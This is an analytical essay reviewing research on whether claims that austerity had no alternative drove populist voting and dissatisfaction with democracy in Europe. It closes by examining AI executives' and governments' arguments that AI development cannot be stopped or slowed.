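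In this invented country, ten voters in a hundred have moved, and the index has risen by 0.29 in the units Hübscher and colleagues use. In the sixteen real countries they studied, the index rose by about 0.25 on average between 1980 and 2015. They estimate that a large austerity package adds about 0.1. For the index to rise that much in the invented country, three or four voters in a hundred would have to move.

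The index can also rise when nobody switches to a fringe party. If a quarter of the central parties' voters in the first example stay at home, the fringe parties' share of the vote grows and Dalton's index reaches 3.9. It does not measure populism either. Italy's Five Star Movement, which fitted neither left nor right, won 25.6% of the vote in 2013. Hübscher and colleagues had no left-right position for it, so their polarisation figure leaves out the most successful new populist party of that decade.

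The political scientist Chris Hanretty pointed out this gap and repeated the analysis with four other measures of where parties stand. The estimated effect of austerity on polarisation shrank by between a quarter and three quarters, and it was not statistically significant with any of the four measures. Hanretty still thought the effect was very likely positive. Hübscher and colleagues replied that they had deliberately kept each party's position fixed to isolate the movement of voters. If the main parties move closer together while voters leave them, an index that follows both movements may show no change.

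This is a good reason. But they disclosed that they had first looked for an effect on polarisation using a measure based on party manifestos and found none, and a second measure is somewhat less trustworthy in that case. Their result for the non-mainstream vote is more solid because it doesn't need a left-right scale.

### When both main parties back the cuts

In March 2018 Hübscher and colleagues surveyed about 2,200 people in each of Germany, Portugal, Spain and the UK. They first told everyone that the country had run high deficits for several years and that its debt was rising. Each respondent then read a scenario about the main centre-left and centre-right parties (Labour and the Conservatives in the UK), with one in government and the other in opposition. Each party proposed either to "cut spending and increase taxes" or to keep spending stable without raising taxes.

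Each of the two parties could make either of two proposals, which gives four combinations, and swapping the party in government makes eight scenarios. Each respondent saw three of these, chosen at random, and after each one could choose any party to vote for or say that they would not vote.

The baseline is the case in which neither the centre-right nor the centre-left party wants cuts. When only the centre-right proposed them, it lost support and the centre-left did particularly well, so their combined support barely changed. When both proposed cuts, other parties gained in all four countries, and abstention rose by less. In the charts published by Hübscher and colleagues, the combined shift to other parties and abstention is no more than about 15 percentage points in any country. In Portugal, the gain for non-mainstream parties alone was not statistically significant.

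Those who left went to both radical and moderate parties. Two radical left parties, Die Linke in Germany and the Left Bloc in Portugal, gained the most in their countries. In Spain, Podemos and Ciudadanos gained the most, and in Britain some voters went to the Liberal Democrats.

The experiment is the best available test of what happens when voters have no alternative, because no one can observe the same country going through the same crisis twice, once with an opposition that refuses the cuts and once with one that accepts them. It approximates this comparison by keeping the debt, the parties and the conservative plan the same and changing only the centre-left's answer. Voters who dislike austerity have a large party to support if the centre-left refuses the cuts, but some of them leave it if it accepts.

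The test has several problems, though. If both parties promise cuts, the cuts are also more likely to happen, so respondents may have been reacting to the money they expected to lose. Naming a protest party in a questionnaire also has no consequences. And in the scenarios the two parties agreed, but nobody claimed that there was no alternative, so the experiment cannot show whether Merkel would have lost fewer voters by defending the same policy in milder words.

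Respondents rewarded centre-left parties for promising not to cut, although Hübscher and colleagues assume in their theory that voters no longer trust those parties to oppose austerity. Perhaps people believe such a promise in a survey but would doubt it in an election. If they would believe it in an election too, mainstream parties can keep these voters by disagreeing with each other about austerity.

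In an early abstract of the paper, Hübscher and colleagues made the narrower claim that voters turned to populists or abstained mainly when a left-wing government made the cuts, and that under a right-wing government they mostly went to the main party of the left. In the published version, the party in government made no significant difference. They warn that this may be only because the detail was too abstract for respondents to care about.

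### Who moved, and to which parties

National totals don't show who changed their vote. *Austerity, Economic Vulnerability, and Populism* (Baccini and Sattler, 2024) uses district results from up to 99 elections in twelve west European countries between 1986 and 2018. It gives each district a populism score, which is the average of experts' ratings of the parties, weighted by each party's vote share there. It then tests whether austerity raised the score more in places with many low-skilled, manufacturing or routine jobs, where people depend more on public support.

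In a summary of their article, Baccini and Sattler say that a standard austerity package raises the populist vote by 3 to 5 percentage points in economically vulnerable districts and has no effect elsewhere. Large packages drove the result, which also held when public finances were sound, so crises alone do not explain it.

The same pattern appears among nearly 87,000 people in the European Social Survey. Without austerity, the parties chosen by people with less than ten years of education were only about 0.05 points more populist, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those chosen by people with more than fifteen years. After austerity the gap was about 0.3 points, which is about six times as large but still small.

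The two studies, both co-written by Thomas Sattler, differ on which parties gain from austerity. Baccini and Sattler found gains only for the radical right, and no change in turnout. Hübscher and colleagues found gains mainly for left-wing parties, none for nationalists, and somewhat more abstention.

The method may partly explain this. Baccini and Sattler compare districts within the same election, and their model excludes nationwide shifts. It would therefore miss a radical-left party's gains if they were even across rich and poor districts, but would detect a radical-right party's gains if they came mainly in old industrial towns.

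Britain provides a more precise test, because the benefit cuts that began in 2010 hit some districts much harder than others. In *Did austerity cause Brexit?* (2019), Thiemo Fetzer compared districts with average exposure to the cuts to districts with little exposure. Support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, rose by roughly 3.5 to 12 percentage points more in the districts with average exposure, depending on the election. The gap opened only after the cuts began. Fetzer concluded that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without austerity. This is plausible because Leave won by less than four points, but in a vote that close, many other things could also have changed the result.

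Estimates of the effect vary widely. Forum New Economy, a German think tank, summarises research on European regions, which found that a 1% cut in public spending raised the vote for extreme parties by about three percentage points. The far right gained more than the far left, and part of the rise came from other voters staying at home. In most of western Europe, 1% of public spending is about half a percent of GDP. The national estimates of Hübscher and colleagues imply that a cut of that size would add only about a third of a point to the non-mainstream vote. Regional and national figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to quote either number as the effect of austerity on voting.

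Euro membership also seems to have mattered. *Global crises and populism* (2019), by Luigi Guiso and co-authors, found that populists gained more from the economic shocks of those years in countries that used the euro than in those that did not. It attributes this to frustration with governments that could do little in response. Alonso and Rubén Ruiz-Rufino (2020), who studied the euro area from 1999 to 2015, likewise argue that established parties lost votes because they put their commitments first. Countries inside the euro also had some of the deepest slumps, so these comparisons don't show whether voters were reacting to the lack of choice or to their loss of income.

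Economic causes explain about a third of populism, according to a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) reported by statsandsociety in *Does economic hardship really explain populism?*. Austerity is among the stronger economic causes, ahead of competition from imports. The other two thirds comes from causes such as culture, the media and the parties' own choices.

### Governments that survived their cuts

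For years, economists argued that voters rarely punish governments for austerity. Alberto Alesina, Dorian Carloni and Giampaolo Lecce (2012) studied nineteen rich countries between 1975 and 2008 and found no evidence that voters systematically remove governments that quickly reduce their deficits. Eric Arias and David Stasavage (2019) studied a period of more than a century and also found little evidence that leaders who cut spending are more likely to lose office.

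These results are compatible with a populist surge, because a governing party can lose many votes and still stay in office. Rajoy's party lost 13 points in 2015, and he remained prime minister until 2018. A majority may even approve of the cuts while a minority badly hurt by them abandons the main parties permanently.

Governments also choose when to cut. If they mostly cut when they feel safe, a low rate of defeat afterwards is weak evidence of how a weaker government would fare. Hübscher, Sattler and Wagner (2021), in *Voter responses to fiscal austerity*, tried to avoid this problem with survey experiments in five countries, in which the researchers decided which respondents faced austerity. In these experiments, austerity sharply reduced the government's chances of re-election. Alesina and his co-authors had considered the same objection and still concluded that many governments can cut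 deficits and stay in office.

Opinion polls and protests react faster than elections. Using data on seventeen countries from 1980 to 2020, Heimberger and Matzner (2026) found in *Austerity erodes the governments that impose it* that cuts and tax rises worth 1% of GDP lowered approval of the government by about 1.6 percentage points within a year. The probability of a major government crisis rose by 17.5 points, of a general strike by 7.8 and of anti-government demonstrations by 7.5. Approval fell by 2.1 points in a downturn, but in an upswing the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

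*Fiscal consolidation and political instability*, the working paper behind the figures, reports that most of these effects fade. The figures also do not show that populists gained from the effects.

### Countries that fit badly

Ireland and Portugal took rescue loans and made some of the deepest cuts in Europe, but neither had an early populist surge. At the Irish election of February 2011, Fianna Fáil, which had governed through the crash, fell from 41.6% to 17.5% of the vote. The defeat was unusually large but otherwise ordinary, as Fine Gael and Labour, both mainstream parties, together gained 18 points and formed the next government. Independents won more of the remaining protest vote than Sinn Féin, the left-wing nationalist party that many scholars class as populist.

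Labour's leader, Eamon Gilmore, had told voters that the choice was between Labour's way and Frankfurt's way, Frankfurt being the home of the ECB. In office Labour carried out the loan programme, and in 2016 its vote share fell from 19.5% to 6.6%. Sinn Féin won only 13.9% that year, but 24.5% in 2020, when the economy was booming and people complained mostly about housing and health care. A defender of the critics' theory could say that Irish voters tried the other mainstream parties first, found no alternative there, and then left. That fits the order of events, but a theory that allows a nine-year delay would fit almost any order.

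No new populist party had broken through in Portugal by 2015, although it should have been the clearest case because its main parties had all endorsed the loan conditions before the 2011 election. Non-mainstream parties did gain about as much by 2015 as the average effect would predict for such large cuts, and the Left Bloc doubled its share to 10.6%. But the Socialists, who took office after the 2015 election, had moved cautiously against austerity before it, so voters who wanted an alternative found one among the existing parties, much as the survey experiments would suggest. The radical-right party Chega won 1.3% in 2019 and 22.8% in 2025, long after the cuts had ended, so austerity is a poor explanation for its success.

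Populist parties also did well where governments had cut little. The Sweden Democrats tripled their vote between 2010 and 2018, while Sweden's public finances were among the healthiest in Europe. Poland's economy grew throughout the crisis, and the populist Law and Justice party won a majority there in 2015. In Finland, the Finns Party rose from 4% to 19% of the vote in April 2011 after campaigning against lending to Portugal. Its voters objected to paying for another country's rescue. Leaders in the creditor countries had called the loans unavoidable too, so Finnish voters may still have been reacting to a claim that there was no alternative, but the studies of spending cuts cannot measure that.

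The long-term trend gives the critics a little more support. Across the sixteen countries, the non-mainstream vote doubled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, and it rose fastest from the mid-1980s to 2000 and again after 2009. So the euro crisis did not start the decline of the main parties. But governments also made many cuts in the 1990s, and Hübscher and colleagues find the strongest effects in that decade and after 2010. Each five-year period has about thirteen packages, so a few unusual elections could produce this pattern.

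Germany is the hardest case for the critics to explain. The AfD, which took its name from Merkel's slogan, campaigned mainly on the euro in 2013, won 4.7% and narrowly missed entering parliament. By the summer of 2015 it was doing no better in the polls, and its founder Bernd Lucke had left. Then several hundred thousand refugees arrived, and the party campaigned against Merkel's decision to let them in. It won 12.6% in 2017 and 20.8% in 2025. Germany ran budget surpluses from 2014 to 2019, so few of the AfD's new voters in those years can have been reacting to cuts at home. In the survey experiment, the Germans who left the main parties over spending cuts favoured Die Linke.

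In some countries, austerity and migration may combine to move voters to populist parties. Hübscher and Sattler's *Public Support for Discriminatory Fiscal Policies* reports survey experiments in France, Germany and the UK in which the prospect of cuts made people more willing to favour natives over foreigners in public spending. Support for such policies was highest among those already far to the right. A government that says it is short of money may make its voters angrier about immigrants. But that can hardly explain the AfD's growth in years when the German treasury had money to spare.

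## Whether voters reacted to lost choice or to lost income

Greece, Ireland and Portugal lost income and choice at about the same time, so election results alone cannot show which loss voters minded. The critics' argument holds only if voters minded the loss of choice in its own right. If people objected only to being poorer, a minister who announced the same cuts as a free decision would have lost just as many votes, and "there is no alternative" would have had little to do with the rise of populism.

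If lost choice mattered, people should have turned against their political system when outside control became visible, even if the economy was no worse than a month earlier. They should have been more forgiving where a government chose similar cuts itself. Among people with the same view of the economy, those who thought their government had no choice should have been more disillusioned. If only income mattered, disillusion should have followed the economy, or people's impression of it, and few would have cared whether the cuts came from Brussels or their own parliament.

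Researchers have mostly tested these predictions with a standard survey question about how satisfied people are with the way democracy works in their country. Dissatisfaction and populist voting often go together, though not always. In *EDMocracy*, Favaretto and Mariani used data on individuals in 26 European countries from 2012 and 2020, and found that the gap between what people expected of democracy and what they thought they were getting predicted both whether they voted and whether they chose populists, even after controlling for economic conditions. Supporting populists may also make people more dissatisfied, since populist politicians spend much of their time telling supporters that democracy is failing them.

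### Satisfaction with democracy in the bailout countries

The euro limited what governments could do from the day they joined, yet satisfaction with democracy grew during the boom that followed. This seems to count against the view that voters care about their government's freedom of action. Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso (2017) argue in *Democracy without Choice* that people had no reason to notice the limits, because the EU enforced its deficit rules loosely, the economy was growing, and financial markets put no pressure on governments. On 3 May 2010, the Greek government signed a memorandum that fixed its policies for years ahead, and Greeks found out how little freedom it had. The Irish, Portuguese and others later found out the same about their own governments. As indirect evidence, Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso show that more people had heard of the ECB and the European Commission after the crisis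 began, and that awareness rose most in the countries in trouble.

They used Eurobarometer surveys, which the Commission sponsors, of 152,196 people in thirteen euro countries between 2002 and 2014. For each country and year they estimated the probability that an otherwise average person was satisfied with democracy. They then compared countries in which the Troika or the ECB had intervened with the rest, by a method called difference-in-differences:

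effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is satisfaction in the countries with an intervention, B is satisfaction in the others, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. Subtracting the change in B removes any change common to the whole euro area. Between 2007 and 2013, satisfaction fell from 60% to 25% in the countries with an intervention and from 73% to 69% in the others. The raw effect is therefore −35 − (−4), or −31 percentage points.

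Countries under intervention also had the worst slumps, so much of the collapse in satisfaction may have nothing to do with lost choice. When Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso allowed for each country's deficit, previous level of satisfaction and own trend, the estimated effect shrank to 19 points for Greece in 2010, 14 points for the countries affected by 2011 and 10 points in 2012. In the model with country trends, they found no effect in 2009, when Europe was in recession but no country had yet signed a memorandum. They concluded that the recession alone could not explain the collapse.

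That check is weaker than it looks. The margin of error for 2009 runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 14, which rules out a fall of 19 points and narrowly rules out one of 14, but not one of 10. The recession also reached households late. By the paper's own figures, disposable income in the countries concerned still grew by about 1% in 2009, then fell by 3.3% in 2010, 4.2% in 2011 and 5.2% in 2012, so people became poorer in the same years that they lost choice. The estimates did hold up with a control for annual income growth, which supports the lost-choice explanation, but the country comparison has no control for unemployment, which passed 25% in Greece and Spain.

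Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso also compare these countries with Germany, where Gerhard Schröder's government began loosening the labour market in 2003, which held down wages. Satisfaction with democracy rose in Germany between 2003 and 2007, and they attribute this to Germans having chosen the policy themselves. But German unemployment was falling by the end of the period, whereas Greece was entering a depression. The reforms also angered some Social Democrats and trade unionists, who broke away to form a new party that helped to create Die Linke.

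Europeans say they want governments to listen. In the European Social Survey of 2012–13, 66% said that a government should change its plans if most people disagreed with them, and 17% said it should carry on regardless. Spaniards gave their government 3 out of 10 for responsiveness, and Danes gave theirs 5.7. But Germans, whose government had more say over the rescue than any other, gave theirs 4, slightly less than the Irish gave theirs. People evidently had reasons other than their government's lack of say over the rescue to think that it wasn't listening to them.

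### Evidence from individual voters

Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso had no survey data on how much freedom people thought their government had, so they inferred this belief from events. Devine (2019), in *Perceived Government Autonomy, Economic Evaluations, and Political Support During the Eurozone Crisis*, used individuals' survey answers instead. The European Election Study had asked people in every EU country to score both their government and the EU from 0 to 10 for responsibility for the economy. Devine compared those who gave the EU the higher score with everyone else, using about 18,000 respondents from 2009 and 21,000 from 2014. If lost choice had turned people against their political system, those who thought the EU was in charge should have been more disillusioned than the rest.

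Voters who held the EU more responsible were no more disillusioned than others. In Italy and Portugal in 2009, their odds of being satisfied with democracy were about 1.4 times as high. In 2014, the survey asked about trust in parliament instead, and Greeks who held the EU more responsible trusted their parliament more. Opinions about the economy mattered much more. The 2014 survey measured expectations for the coming year on a five-point scale, and each step towards pessimism lowered the odds of trusting parliament by about a third.

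This counts against the lost-choice explanation, but holding the EU responsible for the economy is only a rough measure of believing that one's own government has no choice. A Greek might think that the EU dictated the policy and still hold Greek ministers responsible for signing it. Holding the EU responsible may also have two effects that cancel out, since someone who thinks Brussels is in charge has a reason to feel cheated as a voter but also a reason to excuse politicians at home. And people who already despise politicians may well give gloomy answers about the economy too, which would exaggerate the importance of economic opinion. Devine repeated the test on 803 Portuguese voters interviewed in 2012, a year after the rescue, and again found no effect. But the sample was so small that the odds of satisfaction among those who held the EU responsible could have been anywhere from a third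 of other people's to almost double.

*Economic Interventions, Economic Perceptions and Political Support During the Eurozone Crisis*, by Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte, comes closer to an experiment because a survey happened to be under way when Portugal's bailout was approved. Eurobarometer interviewed people in Portugal from 7 to 22 May 2011, and European finance ministers approved the country's rescue loan and its conditions on 16 May. The 245 people interviewed from 17 May on were 6.8 percentage points less likely to trust parliament than the 803 interviewed earlier, after adjusting for age, sex, education and occupation. This was a steep fall, since only about 27% of the whole sample trusted parliament. The later group also had a worse view of the economy, especially of the year ahead. Trust in the government did not change.

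The result is fragile because the later group was on average twelve years younger, and the fall in trust narrowly loses statistical significance once Portugal's regions are taken into account. Portugal had asked for the loan on 7 April, so the news can't have surprised many people. The news also combined lost income with lost choice. The ministers' statement announced years of cuts, and the newspaper *Público* wrote that the country had received an opportunity to change "but without being given the choice".

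Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte therefore tried to divide the effect into parts, using data on all EU members from 2005 to 2015. An intervention lowered average satisfaction with democracy by 0.44 on a scale from 1 to 4. A rise of one percentage point in unemployment lowered it by 0.026, so unemployment would have had to rise by about 17 points to have the same effect. Unemployment lowered satisfaction entirely by changing people's opinion of the economy, which accounted for only about a third of the effect of interventions.

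Lost choice could explain much of the other two thirds, but Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte could not measure it. The remainder also includes everything else they left out, such as disgust at politicians who had let the debts pile up. It may also include some of the economic loss, because a pensioner can think the national economy is improving and still dread the next pension cut. Two thirds is therefore better read as a rough upper limit for lost choice than as an estimate of it.

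### Cuts from Brussels and cuts from home

To separate the two losses properly, a researcher has to keep the policy the same and change who decides on it. Sonia Alonso, who had argued for lost choice in 2017, did this with Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca in a survey experiment in Spain, published as *EU intervention vs. national autonomy* (2020). People's agreement with an economic policy did not depend on whether the Spanish parliament or EU institutions had adopted it. Respondents disliked austerity just as much when their own parliament chose it, and liked a popular policy no less when it came from the EU.

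Alonso and Sánchez-Cuenca also held focus groups, and participants' remarks suggest why. Asked to imagine that the ECB had ordered cuts, one participant concluded that Spain must be in as bad a state as Greece. Another thought the Europeans were cleverer than Spain's own good-for-nothings. So outside control frightened some people because it implied the economy was in trouble, and reassured others who had given up on their own politicians.

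The experiment is strong evidence that Spaniards opposed austerity mainly because of how it affected them. It is weaker evidence about their views of democracy, because it measured agreement with policies. A person may dislike a higher retirement age equally in both cases but still think worse of a political system in which voting cannot lower it again. The experiment also took place in 2017, when Spain's economy was growing and its bank rescue was over.

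If voters became less satisfied with democracy because they had lost choice, returning some choice should make them more satisfied. In July 2020 EU leaders agreed on a pandemic recovery fund with looser conditions than the loans of 2010. Heyne and Ruiz-Rufino (2025), in *Crisis management and attitudes towards democracy*, found that satisfaction with democracy rose after the fund was announced, particularly among people who had lived under strict loan conditions a decade earlier. According to King's College London's *Flexible approach to COVID economic recovery improved trust in democracy* (2025), the countries that responded most included Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Heyne and Ruiz-Rufino attribute the rise to the fund's more cooperative design. But the EU was also promising €750 billion, and people may have been pleased about the money. Like the bailouts, the fund changed both choice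 and income, which makes it hard to tell which one voters reacted to.

Dominik Schraff and Frank Schimmelfennig, whose work Devine summarises, found that the bailouts reduced satisfaction with democracy considerably in Spain and Greece but hardly at all in Ireland and Portugal, and that the effect was gone after six years. They conclude that economic results mattered more than the damage to democratic procedure. The Irish and Portuguese results are a particular problem for the lost-choice explanation, because both countries were under full Troika programmes, whereas Spain had only a partial one.

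Few surveys have asked people directly how much choice they think they have. Heyne, in *There is no alternative?*, describes one from Portugal and Germany that did. It divides economic choice into whether parties offer different economic policies and whether a party in office is able and willing to carry out its promises. In January 2015, Greeks could choose between parties with very different economic policies, but the winning party turned out to be largely unable or unwilling to carry out its promises. Heyne also asks whether people who see less choice are less supportive of democracy, but the abstract doesn't report the result. The data are public (Heyne, Pannico and Lobo 2024, *TINA survey dataset*), so other researchers can test this.

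### Whether constraints excuse a government

A government that says it has no choice is partly hoping that voters will blame somebody else. Kosmidis (2018), in *International Constraints and Electoral Decisions*, tested this in Greece in 2014, shortly before the second loan programme was due to end. The study gave some respondents information meant to change how much room for manoeuvre they thought the Greek government had over the economy. Devine reports that those who came to see the government as more constrained also held it less responsible.

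But it did not change how they voted. People's opinion of the economy was linked equally closely to their support for the government in each group. A minister can apparently persuade voters that a slump was beyond the government's control and still lose their votes over it. Perhaps they think a government with so little control is no use to them, or they vote out of anger and decide afterwards who is to blame.

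Outside involvement can also make people more willing to accept cuts. In one survey experiment, respondents were more likely to support an unpopular package if the IMF took part, because they thought the crisis was then more likely to end. They liked the package less because the IMF would restrict their government's choices, but their hope of recovery outweighed their resentment.

Whether people accept a claim like Merkel's, that any other course would end in disaster, depends on what they expect to happen if they refuse. A survey taken the day before the Greek referendum of July 2015 found that people who expected a no vote to force Greece out of the euro were much more likely to vote yes. Those who thought the lenders would then make a better offer leaned towards no. Many of those who voted no did not believe the warning of disaster.

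People may also believe the warning and still choose the outcome it warns against. Baccaro, Bremer and Neimanns, in *Till austerity do us part?*, asked Italians to imagine a financial crisis in which their country needed a European bailout. Most wanted to keep the euro if the loan came without austerity. If it came with austerity, more people wanted to leave than to stay. Telling respondents that one party or another was to blame for the crisis made no difference. Choosing exit in a questionnaire is much easier than living through bank closures, but the result shows that support for a policy the government calls unavoidable depends heavily on the hardship it causes.

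Voters may also forgive a government that accepts outside demands after resisting them. Researchers who ran an experiment before the Greek election of September 2015 argued that when outsiders restrict what a government can achieve, voters care less about results and more about whether it tried to change an unpopular policy. They found some support for this. Tsipras too said that he had no choice, but he had spent five months looking for an alternative before he accepted the lenders' terms. If voters gave him credit for trying, that would help to explain why they re-elected him two months later.

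### Coming round to the consensus

People who hear only one policy from all the main parties may come to agree with it, rather than grow frustrated as the critics assume. In *Forging support*, Joosten (2024) compared parties' election programmes with the opinions of more than 43,000 people in 30 countries, using surveys from 1996, 2006 and 2016 that covered 60 combinations of country and year. Joosten measured how much space the parties gave to balanced budgets, thrift and similar themes, and used a reversed version of Dalton's polarisation index to measure how far they agreed.

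Voters on low and middle incomes hardly changed their minds when the parties stressed austerity but disagreed about it. When the parties stressed it and agreed, these voters became more supportive of spending cuts in general and less supportive of spending on pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. On those three kinds of spending, people on high incomes shifted about half as much. People on middle incomes shifted slightly more than the poorest, although Joosten had expected the poorest to shift most because they start furthest from the parties' position and may not have heard the case for austerity before. Supporters of left-wing parties also moved a long way towards the consensus.

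Joosten's explanation is that most people hold several half-formed, conflicting opinions about public spending. If every party says the country must live within its means, people think of that first when an interviewer calls. When the parties all agree, voters can't switch to one that better matches their views, so Joosten reads a shift in opinion under consensus as a genuine change of mind.

This reasoning has a gap, because Joosten's main analysis includes only people who named a party they would vote for. It leaves out citizens whom the consensus had driven to stop voting, so those who remain will look more contented than the public as a whole. Greece, Italy and Cyprus are also missing. The results do not hold in every version of the model, and parties may have been following voters' opinions as well as leading them. The finding is also compatible with the experiments of Hübscher and colleagues,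 in which some voters left the main parties when both proposed cuts, since most people could move towards a consensus while a minority moves away from the parties that share it.

*Who is afraid of emergency politics?* (2023) used a survey in 15 EU countries and found that opinions of crisis management during the pandemic also depended largely on people's earlier views of European integration and democracy. It found no widespread disillusionment with rule by emergency.

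Psychologists have found a similar readiness to accept an expected outcome. Shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002) reports that Democrats and Republicans found a candidate's presidency more attractive the more likely it seemed, even when he belonged to the other party. People without a party did not react this way. People seem to feel a need to reconcile themselves to an outcome only if they care about it.

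But people often fight restrictions on their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons tried to explain why people accept some restrictions and fight others. Their participants read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some were told that the government had definitely decided to lower the limits, and others that it probably would but still had to vote. Compared with people who had read nothing about a decision, those who thought the new limit was certain liked it more, and those who thought it was only probable liked it less.

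Those were small experiments about a minor nuisance. Laurin later looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before, and Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favorably just after the inauguration than just before. These field studies support the idea that people become more accepting of a change once it is in force, although they did not repeat the comparison between certain and probable decisions. We also can't infer from a ban on water bottles how people react to losing a third of their pension.

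### When a claim of necessity calms people and when it angers them

No experiment described here varied only the wording. To test the slogan itself, researchers would have to show everyone the same cuts by the same government with the same prospects, then tell half of them that there was no alternative and the other half that the government had chosen the best of several plans. Until then, researchers can only infer the slogan's effect on voters from studies of related factors, such as who decided on a policy or how many parties backed it.

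Those studies suggest that a claim of necessity calms people if they believe it and can bear the cost, especially if the decision is final and no large party disputes it. Joosten's consensus and the speed-limit experiment both support this. The claim is more likely to provoke people if the cost is high or a way out still seems open. Politicians usually make it at the worst time, just before a vote, when the policy is likely but not yet certain. Merkel called the Greek loans "alternativlos" two days before the Bundestag voted on them.

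By this reasoning, anger should fade once the decision is settled, provided that life becomes tolerable again. That fits Ireland and Portugal, where satisfaction with democracy suffered little lasting damage. In Greece, the cuts went on for years, incomes kept falling and each new loan brought another vote, so people never had a settled, tolerable outcome to accept. Lost income probably did most of the harm there, and the loss of choice made it worse because voters had no ordinary way to stop the losses.

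The backfire argument should therefore be more modest. There is little sign that being told they had no choice turned many voters against the system unless they also suffered a painful loss. If the same holds for AI, people who think it is unavoidable should object to it less than people who think it is likely but can still be stopped. Opinion surveys could test this.

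## What AI companies and governments say cannot be stopped

The people who run AI companies and governments mean different things when they say AI cannot be stopped. Some mean that somebody will build ever stronger AI. Others mean that nobody can slow it down, that a rival will get there first, or that every worker will have to use it. A person can believe that somebody will build it and still think that governments could change the pace. Whether people resign themselves to AI or resent it probably depends partly on which of these claims they have heard.

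### Amodei's case against stopping

The fullest recent argument is a 20,000-word essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 26 January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In 2025 he had written that people could not stop the technology but could steer it. Now he ruled out most slowing as well, in four steps:

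1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
2. If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because AI is worth so much to their economies and armies and nobody could enforce a deal.

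Amodei added that the creation of AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps when people first controlled fire. Even if that is true, it implies little about pace, because a technology that somebody was bound to invent could still arrive in 2030 or in 2060. The case against slowing down therefore rests mostly on the last two steps, which are forecasts of what other governments would do.

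Amodei did allow for a "slight moderation". Democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and chip-making machines, then use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards could restrain the race between companies at home. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for such remedies than for its warnings.

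But the remedy is hard to reconcile with the third step. If export controls can hold an authoritarian country back for years, that country would not simply keep going, and governments can slow frontier AI in at least one place. Amodei seems to be making a much narrower claim than "untenable" suggests, which is that democracies cannot slow AI by agreement with their rivals but may be able to slow the rivals by cutting off their supplies.

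Earlier in the essay, Amodei called the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "false and self-fulfilling". His own claim can be self-fulfilling too, but he did not discuss this.

### What different speakers treat as settled

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing returns from beyond an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, so Altman was describing the start of the process as irreversible. OpenAI usually presents less of AI's future as settled. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the company's responsibility as guiding AI's power towards broad benefit, which assumes that AI will be powerful but treats how it will be used as undecided.

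*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, which suggests that AI will arrive sooner or later and improve ordinary life. But most American farms still had no electricity in the mid-1930s because private companies saw little profit in supplying them, and power lines spread quickly only after the federal government began to finance them. This history supports the view that politics decides when a technology arrives and who gets it.

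Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has focused on the use of AI at work. At a Milken Institute conference in May 2025, he said that AI would affect every job immediately and that people would lose their jobs to someone who used it. In his view, then, workers have no choice but to adapt. Huang sells the chips that most of this AI runs on, so he profits if employers believe him, but he may also be right about how they will behave.

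Governments have talked mostly about winning. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes a White House order of January 2025 under which the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice-President J. D. Vance said he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety (Pérez-Urbina, 2025, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*). Neither is a claim that AI cannot be stopped. Treating AI as a race that somebody has to win gives a government a reason to hurry, and implies that its decisions matter a great deal.

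President Trump came closer to one in July 2025, when he compared AI to a newborn baby that the country had to let thrive. "We can't stop it with politics," he said, nor with foolish rules. He could have meant that politics is too weak to stop AI, or that politicians must not try. He probably meant the second, because he was promoting a plan to remove regulations, which makes sense only if regulations can slow AI down.

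Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach read the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany for a 2022 study that Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise. They found that all four governments presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. But each government described a different national path, so they evidently thought they still had some choice about the form AI would take.

### Four reasons and what each leaves open

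People who make these claims give four main reasons, and Amodei gives all of them. Each, if true, would rule out some ways of restraining AI but not others.

| Reason | What would fail if the reason is sound | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific momentum | Keeping the knowledge from everyone for good | Changing when AI arrives, who builds it and in what form |
| Competition between companies | One company stopping alone | A law or agreement that binds all of them |
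| Rivalry with China | One country stopping alone | An agreement between governments, or control of a rival's chips |
| Benefits too great to forgo | Nothing, though restraint would be expensive | Any limit that people think is worth the cost |

A reason that supports the claim in one row may not support the claim in another. Competition between companies is a good reason for Anthropic not to stop by itself, but it doesn't show that Congress shouldn't regulate Anthropic and its competitors together. To argue against such regulation on grounds of competition, a speaker has to bring in China. The claim then depends on whether governments can make and check an agreement, a question of diplomacy on which the head of an AI company has no special expertise.

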